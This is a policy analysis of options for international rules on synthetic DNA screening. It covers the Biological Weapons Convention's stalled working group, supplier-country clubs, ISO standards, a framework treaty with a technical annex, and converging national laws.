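| Security Council resolution | Every UN member | Weeks or months if no permanent member objects | Can bind every country | A new resolution, or a committee that maintains a list |
| Club of supplier countries | Governments that the club admits | Perhaps one or two years | Political; members write the rules into their own laws | Yearly or faster |
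| International standard | National standards bodies write it; any company can use it | About three years | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Review at least every five years |
| Private rules (IGSC, IBBIS) | Companies that sign up | Months | Conditions of membership | Whenever the members agree |

Countries can agree on a treaty quickly if they don't wait for everyone to join. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 countries signed the treaty fourteen months later. China, Russia and the United States have never joined. But a treaty on synthetic DNA without the United States and China would leave out more than half of the companies that make gene-length DNA.

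The Security Council could impose rules on every country without waiting for parliaments to ratify them. It adopted sweeping rules on terrorist financing 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and many governments dislike having fifteen countries make law for the rest. The most realistic use of the Council would be a short resolution stating that the "appropriate controls" Resolution 1540 already requires include screening synthetic DNA. Even that would probably pass only after a frightening incident, so supporters should have a text ready.

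### Where the Biological Weapons Convention stands

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already bans biological weapons and has 189 members, according to Prior, but it has hardly any staff or money. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) puts its 2023 budget at $2.1 million and its permanent staff at four. The OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, had $83.5 million and 500 people.

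In 2022 the BWC's ninth review conference created a working group, open to every member, to find ways of strengthening the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists the seven subjects the group covers: peaceful cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building, verification, national laws, help for countries that suffer an attack, and the convention's organization and finances. The conference also asked for recommendations on two permanent mechanisms, one to review new science and one to support cooperation under Article X. It gave the group 15 meeting days a year until the end of 2026 and urged it to finish by the end of 2025.

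The group missed that target largely because it decides by consensus, so one government can block a decision. CBW Events (2025), a series of meeting reports by Richard Guthrie, names Iran and Russia as the countries that have prevented agreement in recent years. Iran also weakened the results of the 2016 and 2022 review conferences. In December 2024, Russia halted a plan to adopt the two mechanisms early at a special conference, citing an interpretation of the group's mandate that most members rejected. Guthrie considers Iran's objections substantive, whereas Russia seemed to use procedure to prevent discussion.

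CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the December 2025 session ended without a final report. Another session in February made only modest progress. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text by the end of August. This agreement is provisional, because no country has to stand by a paragraph it accepted if the whole report fails.

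The rest includes some of the convention's oldest disputes. The hardest is over sanctions and refused exports. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal, but exporters insist on making their own decisions. Delegates also disagree about whether the new bodies should work by consensus and who can contribute to a cooperation fund. The Netherlands wants the European Union to be able to contribute, but the United States has objected to accepting money from anyone outside the convention's membership.

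The tenth and last planned session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. Delegates must decide whether to adopt the report, which would recommend the two mechanisms and a way forward on verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to reach consensus during the session. If they do, the report will go to the tenth review conference in 2027. Members are due to set the conference's dates at their annual meeting on 14–16 December.

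Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some delegates were already considering another forum, and he suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of the disputed Article X. The Protocol would suit investigations of alleged attacks, but it is poorly suited to rules on selling DNA because it deals with use in war.

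Adopting the report would not create a rule on DNA either. The main recommendations in the October 2025 draft mention neither DNA synthesis nor AI. The proposed verification group would report to the eleventh review conference, expected in 2032. The chair has, however, looked for measures that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately.

The draft encourages members to update their laws on materials with both peaceful and hostile uses, and to try out verification measures with industry. As one of these trials, a few governments could jointly audit their DNA suppliers and give the results to the new group. The draft would also start a review of the annual confidence-building reports in 2027, when governments could propose adding a question about whether each country requires screening.

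### Three ways to use the convention

Alexanian and colleagues make three recommendations for acting within the BWC. The first is that the 2027 conference adopt a statement on synthetic DNA. Their model text calls on members to pass laws ensuring that those who make, transfer or stockpile synthetic nucleic acids with potential for misuse "screen such orders". It covers domestic and international transfers and says that screening should not restrict peaceful trade. They suggest including the statement in the conference's conclusions on both Article IV and Article X.

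This would fix the weakest part of the legal case for screening, which is that the convention's members have never agreed that prevention includes it. But the model text only "calls upon" governments to act, which is weaker than saying Article IV requires them to. It also refers to orders, so it doesn't clearly cover a laboratory that prints DNA on its own machine. Adding "and the use of synthesis equipment" would help.

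Their second recommendation is for the BWC to give governments, companies, scientists and non-profits a place to work out good screening practice. Screening could be a topic for one year's meetings, the subject of its own working group, or a task for the proposed science and cooperation bodies. The last option needs the fewest extra meetings, but it is possible only if the December session and the review conference create those bodies.

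The third is to make domestic and export rules match. At a minimum, both would cover synthetic DNA. A more ambitious version would copy the "genetic elements" wording of export controls into domestic law, and the most ambitious would define sequences by their harmful functions. Alexanian and colleagues want governments to change their own rules and compare experiences, rather than have the convention write a model screening law. That process could later lead to a common approach.

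The main objection is that putting screening under the BWC would expose it to the convention's disputes over inspection and sovereignty. Governments that want an inspectorate could call screening a poor substitute, while governments under sanctions could demand an end to export refusals in return for their consent. A detailed rule on which customers may buy viral genes would be much harder to agree on than a voluntary code, and even a voluntary code can cause disputes. CBW Events reports that in August the United States proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a Chinese-backed code of conduct for scientists. Iran wanted the group to "take note" of them, and China refused anything weaker than "acknowledge".

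A single sentence has a better chance, because it would not create inspectors or a new body. The model text also takes its promise about "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers from earlier review conferences. Reusing old language seems to work in this forum. In August, delegates settled a disputed paragraph on the same subject by rewriting it to recall what those conferences had said.

Supporters should therefore seek the statement in 2027 and negotiate the technical rules elsewhere. If Iran or Russia blocks the statement, supporters will have lost some time in Geneva, but work on screening can continue. If they sought a full protocol instead, the consensus rule would let any one state block the whole project.

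### Clubs, standards and private rules

Patrick and Barton recommend combining the BWC with smaller groups of governments that are willing to do more. Their examples are the Financial Action Task Force and a partnership against impunity for chemical weapons use, which forty countries and the EU formed in 2018. The partnership's members share information about those responsible for chemical attacks and impose sanctions on them.

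For DNA, the important members would be the countries with suppliers, whether or not they are like-minded. The United States and the Soviet Union were Cold War rivals when they and five other governments began meeting in London in 1975, a year after India's nuclear test, to agree on common rules for nuclear exports. Those talks led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including China and Russia. A similar group for DNA could agree on baseline rules within a year or two and update them at annual meetings.

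Countries outside a club tend to see it as a cartel, and developing countries have made this complaint about the Australia Group for decades. A synthetic DNA club should publish its membership criteria, admit any country that enforces the baseline, and let customers everywhere buy on the same terms. It could also invite countries with few suppliers but many customers to help write the rules on legitimate buyers, since those rules affect them most.

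The club could build on ISO 20688-2, which already contains a section on biosecurity. According to Alexanian and colleagues, it says that all DNA producers "should" screen sequences. If screening flags an order, the producer should get a written account of the order's purpose, confirm that the customer has suitable safety measures, and check the customer's institution or research record. But ISO's drafting rules use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so a law that simply told suppliers to follow the standard might leave them free to skip the screening. Legislators would need to make these recommendations compulsory.

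Private rules can appear sooner, but industry groups can also produce competing sets. In 2009 there were two, the IGSC's protocol and a code from the International Association Synthetic Biology, another industry group. A BWC background paper from that year described a disagreement over whether software could handle screening alone or an expert had to review flagged orders. Otherwise the two texts covered much the same material. Nobody knows how many companies follow the association's code today. The IGSC lists 34 members in nine countries, but some members don't make DNA and so aren't bound by its protocol.

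Buyers can also regulate themselves. In 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of commitments that included buying DNA only from suppliers with industry-standard screening. Buying this way costs them almost nothing and sends business to suppliers that screen, but the commitment has no effect on anyone who hasn't signed it.

Private bodies would be more useful if governments gave their work legal force, as they already do in financial reporting. A private board in London writes accounting standards, and more than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use them. The EU examines each standard before making it law, so public authorities keep the final decision. IBBIS could similarly draft technical rules for screening, and governments would decide whether to adopt them. It would need funding that doesn't depend on the suppliers it writes rules for, and board members from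 countries where few of those suppliers are based.

### Who has called for international action

Patrick and Barton propose one of the broader plans: a stronger BWC, tighter and more universal requirements for DNA screening, international standards for high-risk laboratories, and safeguards against terrorists using AI to design weapons. They also discuss a 2020 proposal by Kazakhstan's president for an International Agency for Biological Safety, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would set up a universal export-control system and analyze mandatory reports from every country. Patrick and Barton doubt that the major powers would agree to it now, so they favor smaller groups in the meantime.

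NTI has focused on building things that governments could later adopt. It proposed the shared screening tool that IBBIS now offers, and it wants voluntary peer review of countries' BWC reports and a UN mechanism to determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. In 2025, more than 35 AI and biology specialists from NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* issued a call for action by governments, industry, scientists and funders. In that call, NTI (2025) warned that AI could help people get around DNA screening, disease surveillance and medical treatments, and that weaker defenses could make biological weapons look more useful to an attacker.

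Several of these efforts cross the main political divides. CACDA and NTI issued a Chinese-American statement in favor of mandatory screening. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of an unofficial dialogue, mainly about military AI, among American, Chinese and other experts, including retired generals and diplomats. The institutions it lists include universities in Tianjin and St Petersburg and a military research institute in India.

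Computer scientists have made more general appeals. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among leading scientists, issued a statement in London in April 2026. Signatories of its earlier statements include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026, a deadline they are about to miss. It covers AI as a whole, so an agreement on DNA orders would meet only a small part of its request.

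### Is an agreement premature?

In his CEPA article, James Lewis also argues more broadly that calls for an international agreement are premature. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, he writes, American and Soviet leaders who remembered the Second World War shared a fear that gave them a basis for negotiation. He sees no such shared fear about AI and biology today.

Leaders show less alarm than scientists do, but every current leader has lived through a pandemic, and the BWC didn't follow a biological crisis. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because President Nixon considered their effects unpredictable and uncontrollable, and the treaty was ready for signature three years later. Governments also find it easier to agree about terrorists than about each other. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously, with Chinese and Russian votes, because no permanent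 member wanted private groups to have these weapons. Screening synthetic DNA orders addresses the same threat.

Lewis's second objection is that the powers that matter are unwilling. He thinks China believes it can manage the risk without slowing down, finds Russia's thinking unclear, and says the Trump administration prefers to discuss trade and business. Since he wrote in August, the United States and China have agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which weakens his point about China a little, but Russia's conduct in Geneva supports his objection.

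But a screening agreement could start without Russia. Lewis wants the leaders of the major nuclear powers to back any AI agreement, which makes sense for a promise about weapons programs. For screening DNA orders, South Korea and Germany have suppliers or many customers, so they matter more than some countries with nuclear arsenals. Buyers could exploit Russia's absence, but Russian suppliers would still need approval to sell to member countries.

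Lewis is more convincing when he argues that every extra participant makes agreement harder. The BWC group has met for more than 50 days without reaching agreement. He would keep the talks out of the United Nations and would not let companies or non-profits participate as equals with governments, because he fears they would turn the talks into a seminar. The best approach is to start with a small group of countries and let others join later. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, but every UN member eventually joined. Suppliers don't need a vote, but negotiators who don't consult them are likely to write rules that can't be followed in practice.

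Finally, Lewis says AI isn't a weapon and that governments can best deal with its effects on weapons by amending existing agreements. He is probably right about a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, since the BWC already covers such use. But no existing agreement fits DNA suppliers well. BWC members have never amended the convention. The Australia Group can change its lists easily, but it deals with exports and doesn't include China. Lewis's article doesn't discuss DNA screening, and most of his objections concern the difficulty of defining and limiting AI. A screening agreement would regulate the sale of a physical product, whoever or whatever designed it.

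All this rests on his view that biological weapons are easy to make but so hard to control that few people would want to use them, and that AI doesn't change this. His history is shaky. He counts only two attacks, one in a salad bar and one on a subway, but the subway attackers used sarin, a chemical, and he leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the subway attack, turned to sarin after failing with anthrax, which shows that biological weapons are harder to make than he suggests. Fear of infecting their own side may well restrain armies, but it matters much less to a group that wants to end the world.

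Lewis's arguments give governments good reason not to begin with a universal treaty on AI and biology, but much less reason to reject a narrow agreement on screening among the countries that sell most synthetic DNA.

### A framework treaty with a technical annex

If those countries later want binding rules, they could write a treaty with the lasting duties in its main text and the details that will need to change in an annex. The main text would require each member to make its suppliers screen orders and customers, keep records, accept audits and serve customers in all member countries on equal terms. The annex would contain the minimum order length, the common list of sequences, the tests for screening software and the evidence that customers can use to show they are legitimate. Parliaments would ratify the treaty once, and officials could then change the annex without asking them again.

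A DNA treaty could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for making technical changes. After a member proposes a change, the executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council supports the change and no member objects within another 90 days, it takes effect 180 days later, so an uncontested change takes about a year. If any member objects, the full conference decides, and it can approve the change by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. BWC members have no comparable way to overrule a country that refuses to agree.

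A year is too long to wait to list a newly discovered dangerous sequence. The treaty could let a scientific committee add it to the list immediately for up to twelve months, after which the entry would lapse unless the members confirmed it. Adding new duties or extending the treaty to other products would still require ratification.

Some governments will object to agreeing in advance to follow rules they haven't seen. The treaty could let a member reject a change within a fixed period, as the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations do. The United States rejected a set of amendments this way in July 2025. In a DNA treaty, a country that opted out of a stricter screening test would remain a member, but other members could stop accepting its suppliers' certificates for the sequences covered by that test.

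AI design tools should go in a separate, optional protocol. Governments disagree far more about AI than about DNA orders, so covering both in one text would delay agreement on DNA orders.

Leaving details to an annex can also postpone an argument without settling it. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its rules on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits from them to an annex they had yet to negotiate. Countries can't sign the agreement until that annex is finished, and sixteen months after adopting it they were still negotiating the annex, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). A DNA treaty should open for signature with a short first annex in place, perhaps containing the 50-nucleotide minimum and an existing export-control list.

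The treaty also needs a threshold for taking effect. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the listed chemicals, had ratified it. For DNA, the threshold could be ratification by countries that together have half of the suppliers of gene-length DNA. By the counts given earlier, if all the other countries ratified, the treaty could take effect without China (with 66% of suppliers) or without the United States (about 75%), but not if both stayed out (41%).

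### Letting national laws converge first

Governments can adopt national rules before any of this is settled. New Zealand's bill would cover resellers and benchtop machines as well as DNA companies. The EU's proposed Biotech Act also includes rules for benchtop machines, and a 2025 report recommended that South Korea adopt its own screening system. In the United States, the AI and DNA executives who signed the June open letter asked for a national law.

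National laws may not match. A 2023 French order regulates sequences from listed viruses if they are longer than 800 base pairs or encode more than 75% of a viral protein. Under the new American policy, suppliers screen anything of 50 nucleotides or more. These rules don't contradict each other, because the French one governs who may handle the material and the American one governs which orders to check. But a supplier that sells in both countries must apply two definitions, and each new law could add another. Once companies have built their software and paperwork around one set of rules, they will lobby against changing them.

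Legislators can prevent much of this now with two clauses. One would base the law's technical requirements on a shared baseline that regulators can update. The other would let regulators accept a foreign supplier's certificate if it is based on equivalent tests and audits. A supplier in Singapore could then qualify once and sell to customers in Auckland, Brussels and Boston. Once enough countries have such clauses, a treaty would mostly record what they already do and make it harder for a later government to stop.

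The law on foreign bribery began in one country and later became an international convention. In 1977 the United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials. Those companies complained that European competitors could still pay bribes and, in some countries, deduct them from their taxes, so successive American governments pressed other countries to pass similar bans. The members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on a convention in 1997. If Congress passed a DNA screening law, American suppliers would have the same reason to push for such laws abroad, but reaching an agreement could also be slow, since the bribery convention came twenty years after the American ban.
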